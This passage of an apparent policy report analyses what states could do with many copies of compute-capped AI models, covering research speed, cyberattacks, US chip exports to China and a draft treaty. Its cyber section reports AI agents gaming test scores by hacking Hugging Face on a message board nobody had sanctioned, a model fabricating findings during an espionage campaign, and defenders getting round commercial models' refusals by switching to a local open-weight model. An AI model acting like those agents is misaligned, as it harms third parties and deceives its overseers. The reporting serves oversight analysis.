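| −0.5 | 2.3× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 32× |
| 0 | 3.2× | no ceiling |

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, thinks ρ is close to zero. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that economists' low estimates come from ordinary industries and modest changes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of adding millions of AI researchers. A low ρ would also mean that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make the work only a few times faster, which he finds hard to believe. Better researchers would choose more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the failures sooner. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Davidson and his colleagues therefore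 expect a shortage of chips to become a constraint only after AI has sped up research a great deal.

Epoch AI's researchers are more sceptical. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), from the group's newsletter, points out that labs' computing grew along with their research staff, so past progress doesn't show what extra researchers would have achieved without extra chips. If researchers and chips are strong complements, meaning that each adds much less without more of the other, estimates that credit the progress to staff alone are too high.

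Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer the question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, computing and researchers substitute for each other. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they are complements. Both results are uncertain because the data cover only four labs.

The dispute matters less for a state that runs a few hundred times its present number of copies than for one that runs millions of times as many, because the two sides' estimates differ widely only at very large increases. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times the copies gives ten times the effort, which in the table speeds progress by a factor of about two to three whichever side is right.

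### How much computing past innovations took

If experiments are the bottleneck, a cap on computing might slow AI research even when it doesn't limit the number of researchers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on past innovations. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in those models or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, as well as the combined speed of the chips the researchers had used.

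Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all the transformer experiments in 28 hours. Nine of the innovations used negligible FLOP. Several do the same mathematics more efficiently, so testing them doesn't require training a whole model, though it may require many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing the memory needed for training among chips, took negligible FLOP but hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

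Barnett then counted the innovations whose estimated requirements would have fallen below two kinds of cap. One limits the total FLOP an actor may use in a given period, for example 10^21 a month. The other limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own. A cap at the FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

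Both caps are far stricter than most agreements would impose. A run cap limits each model separately, so a laboratory can stay within it while running thousands of small experiments. A cap of 100,000 H100s on a state's holdings would allow 12,500 teams with eight chips each, and the state could staff many of them with copies of a permitted model.

Barnett's method has errors in both directions. The published experiments don't include failed attempts, follow-up tests at larger scale or anything the closed labs kept secret, so the true figure is higher. But researchers under a cap would economise, and some could run their chips for longer. The data don't cover post-training methods, such as reinforcement learning.

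The total FLOP used to develop innovations also grew about 2.5 times a year, among those that used more than a negligible amount. On that trend, Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP in 2028, with hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and thinks that caps at those levels may slow progress. Such caps would still do little to constrain a large state, because 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation deliver 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

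### What more copies could repair

Cheap experiments are of little use to copies that cannot do good research. Finkelstein, the Texas biologist, thinks that AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", according to Recul. If so, a state could add many copies and still have too few experts to direct them. Whether more copies can make up for this shortage depends on what mistakes they make.

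A copy might settle for its first attempt, but an operator can fix much of this by running extra copies and ordering fifty attempts instead of one. Extra copies help less with another possible weakness, reusing existing ideas, because they all have the same parameters. Giving them different instructions or using a mixture of models would add some variety.

Somebody then has to pick out the best result, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested often failed at this even when one of their attempts was correct. Voting among copies helps only if the copies make different mistakes. When three judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time if they err independently, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. If a model tended to prefer its own work to better work by people, its copies would probably share that bias, so using a thousand of them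 as judges wouldn't correct it. Human judges could, but they can read only a limited number of reports.

These weaknesses matter less where a measurement can replace judgement. Researchers can find out whether a change speeds up training or lowers the loss by measuring the time or the loss. Much of the research in Barnett's list can be tested this way. This is consistent with AISI's finding that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work. A state could therefore get useful improvements in training methods from copies with poor judgement, although it would still need people, or better models, to decide which lines of research to pursue.

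### Why AI research is a special case

Unlike a new enzyme, a new training method makes the next AI model better. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained today with 10^26. This would happen even if the run cap stayed the same and every developer obeyed it, so audits of each training run would find no violation.

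Copies of permitted models could shorten that time. By the table above, running a hundred times as many copies, with λ at 0.5 and no more computing for experiments, would make progress 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast and cut the four years to between 16 and 28 months. This calculation is rough because the threefold yearly gain came from a period when labs' computing was growing fast, so progress with a fixed stock of chips would start from a slower pace. Improvements may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

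Once the copies find a better training method, the state can use it to train a more capable model under the same cap and put that model to work on the next round of research. It can also use the method to train a smaller model of the same ability and run more copies on the chips it has. For this reason, some proposals would limit the computing used for AI research, and MIRI's draft agreement would ban some of that research.

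## Cyber operations: an espionage campaign in 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

A state can also use copies of a permitted model to break into other people's computers. Much of this work is trial and error, which many copies can do at once, and an agent often finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked. In 2025 a state-linked group used a model already on the market for an espionage campaign. In 2026 about 700 agents running OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face together, although nobody had told them to.

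### The campaign against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, and its own software mainly connected these tools to Claude and divided the work among many copies of Claude.

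Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. At those ratios, one person could oversee roughly 20 to 30 intrusions at once.

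That figure may be too high, because the operators also had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The whole account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude.

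### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended each agent to work in isolation.

The evaluation organisation METR later sent two of its staff, with a colleague from Redwood Research, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

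The agents seem to have been trying to raise their test scores. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. (OpenAI's version had no such check.) They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked, which METR thinks was a stronger motive than finding solutions to the tasks.

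OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after gaining a first foothold, they had administrative access in several parts of the system. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The delay shows that an operator running this many copies may not know what the copies are doing.

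Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to Fortune (2026). Most failed, but together they gave the attackers a way in. When one agent found a weakness and another confirmed it on the board, hundreds switched to exploiting it.

One agent did much of the coordinating. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that traced back to it. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts", the same overlap that λ measures in models of research. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. But the group never found the general cheat it wanted, and METR can't say how much the coordination helped overall.

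These findings come from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to redact their report.

The incident shows what many copies can do together, but not what any state intends. A state could give its agents a target and a proper way to communicate from the start, which might reduce the duplicated effort. OpenAI warns that attackers may deliberately use such groups of agents.

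Running 700 agents would not take many chips. By the earlier estimate, one H100 can hold five copies of a small model with long contexts, so 700 copies would need 140 chips. OpenAI's models are probably much larger, but even if each agent had needed its own server with eight H100s, far more than operators normally allow, 700 agents would have used 5,600 chips.

### Longer attempts

An attacker with more computing power can make each attempt longer or make more attempts. AISI has tested both. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work with the security company Irregular that raised the limit on each attempt to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

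The success rate again rose with the logarithm of the token budget. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. But attempts at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average.

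In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models they compared on 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low score and the newest at a high one. In the test, the models received confirmation when they succeeded, which real attackers don't always get.

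Splitting a token budget into shorter attempts can be a mistake. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model it tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would all fail. Liu and colleagues' finding that fresh sessions eventually beat a longer one applies only when each session is long enough to complete the task.

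### More attempts

If each attempt is long enough and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the enzyme search.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two values of p for The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The table also lists two lower values for harder targets.

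| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 30% (GPT-5.5) | 66% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 60% (Mythos Preview) | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Ten attempts are too few to measure p well. Three successes are compatible with a p anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If p is near 7%, ten more attempts by GPT-5.5 would have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success.

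A large state running 100,000 H100s at 10% utilisation could attack about 430 networks a day in this way, with ten attempts on each. This assumes 100 million tokens per attempt and a model with 10^12 active parameters, again a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. Ten attempts would then use a billion tokens and 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Real networks would be harder to attack than AISI's, which have no active defenders and where the models start with access already gained. If a defence cut the chance of success per attempt to 1%, an attacker would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

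Real attempts are rarely independent, however, because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 60% chance of success on half of all networks and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, the same as GPT-5.5's on The Last Ones, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen network succeeds is only 50%, compared with 97% if the attempts were independent.

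*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) tested up to ten attempts on three sets of hacking exercises, and each extra attempt added less than the one before. Gains would shrink somewhat even if attempts were independent. But the paper also cites earlier work in which the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^−b when k is large, where b is a positive constant. That is much slower than the decline expected from independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, and a mixture of easy and nearly impossible tasks would produce it. Letting each agent take more steps also helped less than it might have, because some agents kept repeating the same command.

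A live target can also change between attempts. A failed attempt may set off an alarm, and once the defenders fix the weakness, p falls for every later attempt. One event can stop many copies at once, as when Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts. When agents share what they learn, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's early discovery raises the other agents' chances of success, so the formula can underestimate the attacker's chances.

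An espionage service may be willing to settle for whichever companies it can break into, in which case the expected number of successes is p × n. Suppose the "handful" in the 2025 campaign was five successes, or one in six targets. At that rate, 3,000 targets would yield 500 intrusions, and 100 to 150 operators could oversee all of them at once. The rate would probably change with the choice of targets, but duplicated effort is a small problem in this kind of work.

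### Defenders need inference too

A limit on running models would also restrict the people trying to stop attacks. Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, which helped it notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that, to work out what the attackers had done, staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which they ran on the company's own machines. Agents using this model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

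Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports the same refusals and switch to a local model. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

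The more attempts attackers make, the more records defenders have to read, including records of failed attempts. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing to study some 1,300 transcripts and the message board. A country that ran few models of its own would have to buy this kind of analysis from abroad during an attack, or do without it.

Extra tokens may still help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 39 hacking challenges and 31 questions about attacks recorded in a company's logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 each and 86% with a limit of $2.10. On the log questions, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 500 more tool calls. The strongest models came close to their best scores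 within about 20 tool calls, and success depended on looking in the right places. The logs had been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without reading them, so the log scores are probably too high.

Kassianik and colleagues also counted refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. On the log questions, Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol never refused. Refusals by commercial models therefore do little to stop a state that has chips and an open-weight model, but they can hinder a defender who has only a commercial account.

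Besides investigating attacks, defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses. This takes much the same skills as attacking them, so it should benefit from more computing in a similar way. When AISI used several frontier models to attack a copy of its own systems, all of them found faults worth fixing, and the institute expects they would find more with larger budgets.

Defenders who can run more copies will find more weaknesses, but unless they also fix them faster, much of the benefit will come too late. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) cites Verizon's figures for 2025, when companies fully fixed only 26% of the weaknesses on a US government list of those that attackers were known to be using. The median time to fix one was 43 days, while an attacker can use a new weakness the same afternoon.

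### What a run cap would have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training FLOP of the models used in these incidents. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, would very probably have prohibited these models if it had taken effect before they were trained. The espionage group would then have had to use a weaker model, which might have made more mistakes and needed more supervision. Extra computing could have made up for some of this, since an agent can easily check whether a login works. A cap that took effect after Claude was trained would not have affected the campaign.

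The group might not have needed Claude either. Provos, a security engineer, found weaknesses by using his own software with several models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1. He argues that the software organising the work matters more than the choice of model. These demonstrations come from only one practitioner. GLM 5.1 may have been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but its parameters are already public.

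To run an open-weight model, the group would have needed its own chips or access to someone else's. In 2025 it used Anthropic's service instead, so a cap on China's chip holdings would not have stopped it. Anthropic could cut the group off because it ran the model and monitored how customers used it. No company could have done this if the group had run an open-weight model in a state data centre.

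At Hugging Face, the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A cap loose enough to permit GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore probably have permitted both models. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The difference between the models' shares may partly reflect how many agents ran each one, but it suggests that the kind of training mattered as well as the amount, and a limit on total FLOP would not have distinguished between kinds of training.

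A cap on training runs that permitted the models would also have let OpenAI launch tens of thousands of copies. With a tenth as many copies, fewer agents could have joined the attack, but they might still have found each other. Agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and others had used a similar board in training runs since May.

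## Economic advantage: sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

A state can also put copies of a permitted model to ordinary work, such as writing software, answering customers or checking designs. How many copies China can run depends partly on how many chips it can buy from Nvidia, and the US government changed its rules on these sales several times between April 2025 and November 2026. The dispute was mainly about the H20, which is slow at training but can produce text about as fast as an H100, and the H200, which is good at both.

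### Why the H20 suits inference

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it adopted total processing performance (TPP) as its main measure. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits by cutting its processing speed to about 15% of the H100's. The limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 has.

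Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads parameters and stored context from its memory, often limits how fast copies run. Processing speed matters more in training, because the chip uses each parameter it fetches to process thousands of tokens. The table applies this to the earlier example, a model with 10 billion active parameters, with each copy holding 100,000 tokens of context.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chips to train the model in 90 days | Copies per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
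|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,170 | 6 | 270 |
| H100 | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 325 | 5 | 220 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 325 | 10 | 340 |

The last column is an upper limit. For each round of tokens, the H20 reads 10 GB of parameters once and 13 GB of context for each of six copies, or 88 GB in all. It can do this about 45 times a second.

The H20 does worse with short contexts. A hundred copies each generating 50 tokens a second would use about two-thirds of the chip's peak computing speed, compared with a tenth of an H100's. The H20 is also slow at reading long prompts, because a chip processes the tokens of a prompt together, much as in training.

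H100-equivalents, like TPP, measure only processing speed, so a cap that limited chip holdings to 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow about 670,000 H20s. Those H20s could hold 4 million of the long-context copies, while 100,000 H100s could hold only 500,000.

### From the H20 ban to the stockpile in Hong Kong

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. The requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that the Trump administration imposed it, not Biden's. By mid-July Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again, Fortune (2025) reported, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Large orders did not follow, and H20 sales in the quarter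 to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of an Nvidia earnings call.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips, including the H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

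The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau wants to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's. The limit resembles a cap on relative holdings, but it applies to each product separately and does not count the chips that China makes or the newer Nvidia chips that American companies can buy.

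Beijing then became the main obstacle. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, testified that China's policy had kept any sales from becoming final, according to The Washington Times. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. The first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. About 600,000 were waiting there by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

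On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stock in Hong Kong. Either the reported stock is too high or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters.

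Two days later a new rule took effect on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. In its reasons, the Bureau refers to running advanced models as well as training them. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, enough to run some 76,000 short-context copies of the example model.

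The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This arrangement would be of little use for a large training run but would work well for inference.

### The arguments over selling

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep needing them, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will lose revenue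 that would have funded better chips.

Opponents think the computing power is worth more to China than the sales are to the United States. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that revenue is a weak reason to relax American chip controls, which exist mainly because such chips could help China's military build-up. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little in return for the H200 and that China did not even want it.

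Events in 2026 mostly count against the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Beijing is keeping out hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips and steering Chinese companies to domestic processors for inference, which shows that it does not intend to stay dependent. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had warned, after the H20 decision, that the plan to keep China on American technology did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance. But Beijing's restrictions also meant that the sales added less to China's computing power than opponents had feared.

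Chinese companies want the chips far more than their government does. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

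### The gap in chips, and what a run cap does to it

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count, which it dates to 2025, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to named companies, most of them American, and attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and to owners Epoch could not identify. If all 15.7 million were American, the United States would have 14 times as many chips as China. If the other 3.36 million were also all secretly Chinese, the ratio would still be 3.5 to 1.

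Both countries have added chips since then. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter. The licensed sales to China equaled about 2% of that forecast. If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, China's count would rise by more than half, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If each RTX card had a quarter of an H100's computing power, which is only a guess, adding 3 million of them would bring the count to about 2.5 million. That would still be only an eighth of the earlier world total, though it excludes chips that Huawei and other Chinese makers have produced since the count.

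A cap on training runs would not close this gap. If China's 1.12 million chips matched H100s, they could deliver 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in under 40 minutes at 40% utilisation, so China could train any permitted model. The best Chinese and American models would be about equally capable, apart from differences due to data and training methods. The United States would still have up to 14 times as many chips to run its models, including those that its companies now use for larger training runs.

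### Copies as added labour

One way to value this capacity is to treat copies as extra workers. The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), considers an economy in which computing can do all the work that growth depends on. In the long run, output then depends on a simple sum:

output ≈ A × (people + computing ÷ computing needed to do one person's work)

A is the output of one worker. Once computing does much more work than people do, doubling the computing nearly doubles output.

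Suppose that each chip runs five agents and that each agent does one person's job. About 160 million people work in the United States and about 730 million in China. The 15.7 million chips would then add 78 million workers to the American workforce, an increase of 49%. China's 1.12 million chips would add 5.6 million workers to its workforce, an increase of less than 1%.

American productivity figures show nothing on this scale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is close to the average since the late 1940s. If agents had added even 5% to the workforce during the year, that alone would have raised output per hour of human work by about 5%.

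Part of the explanation is that many chips are busy with training and experiments. Another part is that copies cannot yet do every task in a job, and the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Suppose that copies can do a share s of all work, that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and that people move to the tasks copies can't do. Then even unlimited computing raises output per person to at most:

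1 ÷ (1 − s)

| Share of work that copies can do | Largest possible output per person |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× |
| 30% | 1.4× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 100% | no limit |

The last row is Restrepo's case. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) shows that the long-run outcome depends on whether some tasks will always be too complex for machines.

In the other rows, extra chips stop adding output once a country has enough to do all the work that copies can do. At 30%, the United States could use 69 million agents, slightly fewer than the 78 million in the example. China, with its larger workforce, could use about 310 million, or 56 times as many as its chips could run. On these assumptions, another million chips would be worth a great deal to China and almost nothing to the United States. At 90%, both countries would have far fewer chips than they could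 use.

Employers also take time to reorganise work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024, found average time savings of only about 3% and no measurable effect on pay or hours. Both studies predate agents that can work alone for hours, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do. They are better evidence of how long a useful tool takes to change a whole economy's output. A state that got its companies to adopt AI faster could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

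The price of H200 servers in China, by contrast, suggests that companies expect more computing to pay for itself, whatever the national statistics show so far. But some of these companies want the computing for training, and part of the price reflects scarcity.

### A large advantage is not yet dominance

Having 14 times as many AI copies would not make the leading state dominant, in the sense that it could impose its terms and the other state could neither resist nor catch up. If λ, the measure of duplicated research effort, is 0.5, then 14 times as many AI researchers do only 3.7 times as much effective research. China's 1.12 million chips could also run 5.6 million long-context agents using the small model, enough for a great deal of cyber defence and attack. Its nuclear deterrent does not depend on how many chips it has.

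A lead could become dominance if it kept growing. If two economies started at equal size and one stagnated while the other grew 2% a year, the growing one would be 22% larger after ten years. At 10% a year, it would be 2.6 times as large. A gap that large would probably require model copies that could do nearly all work, including building chip factories and power stations, so that extra output quickly turned into more copies. Faster AI research could have a similar effect, since better training methods make each permitted model more useful on the same chips.

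China's government cannot know how large the gap would become, so it might reasonably refuse an agreement that made the gap permanent, even if it thought dominance unlikely.

### What would make China sign

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries.

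Beijing could see a run cap on its own as the kind of deal it is expected to reject. China would give up the chance to overtake American models by training larger ones, while the United States kept most of the chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. It limited Japan's battleships to three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan signed, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. At fourteen to one, the chip ratio would be much worse for China than the treaty's five to three was for Japan.

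China has a reason to sign if it expects to do better with the agreement than without it. Throttling would leave China worse off without an agreement, and access to more chips or a limit on American holdings would make the agreement more attractive. Threatening to throttle works only if it would take away something China would otherwise have. Beijing is already keeping out most of the H200s, so a threat to withhold them would put little pressure on China. Restrictions on rented computing, graphics cards or the machines that make chips would probably hurt more.

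Beijing also has to believe the threat of restrictions and the promise to lift them. Within eight months in 2025, the United States banned the H20, permitted it, demanded a share of the revenue and then offered to sell a far faster chip. In August, Fortune observed that Trump seemed to be using chip controls as a tool for economic deals. Chinese negotiators might conclude that they could get the next restriction lifted by making a trade concession instead of accepting a limit on AI.

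Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are unlikely to give Washington lasting leverage. It says that smugglers evade the controls, reportedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that developers such as DeepSeek have learned to build strong models with less computing power. It adds that countries now compete to adopt AI quickly as well as to build the best model.

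The efficiency argument is strong against the idea that export controls can keep China's models far behind, but weaker when applied to how many copies each country can run. If a new method halves the computing each copy needs, both countries can run twice as many copies, and the ratio between them stays the same. Only methods that the United States lacks would shift the ratio in China's favor, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies.

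The paper proposes several controls in addition to export controls. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, check who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrict what queries people may run on a model and at what scale. The query restrictions would limit inference directly, which a cap on training runs does not do. A cloud company could enforce them on its customers, but not on a state that runs an open-weight model in its own data centres.

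## Locating and counting chips: the MIRI draft agreement

To limit what a state runs in its own data centres, inspectors would need access to the chips. In November 2025, MIRI, whose limit of 10^24 FLOP came up earlier, published a plan for this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, on which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

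### The limits on training and research

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit the training code and let inspectors see the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then check that the run uses only methods on an approved list and approve it in writing. (In an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.) Developers need no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, an amount that 16 H100s can reach in about a week.

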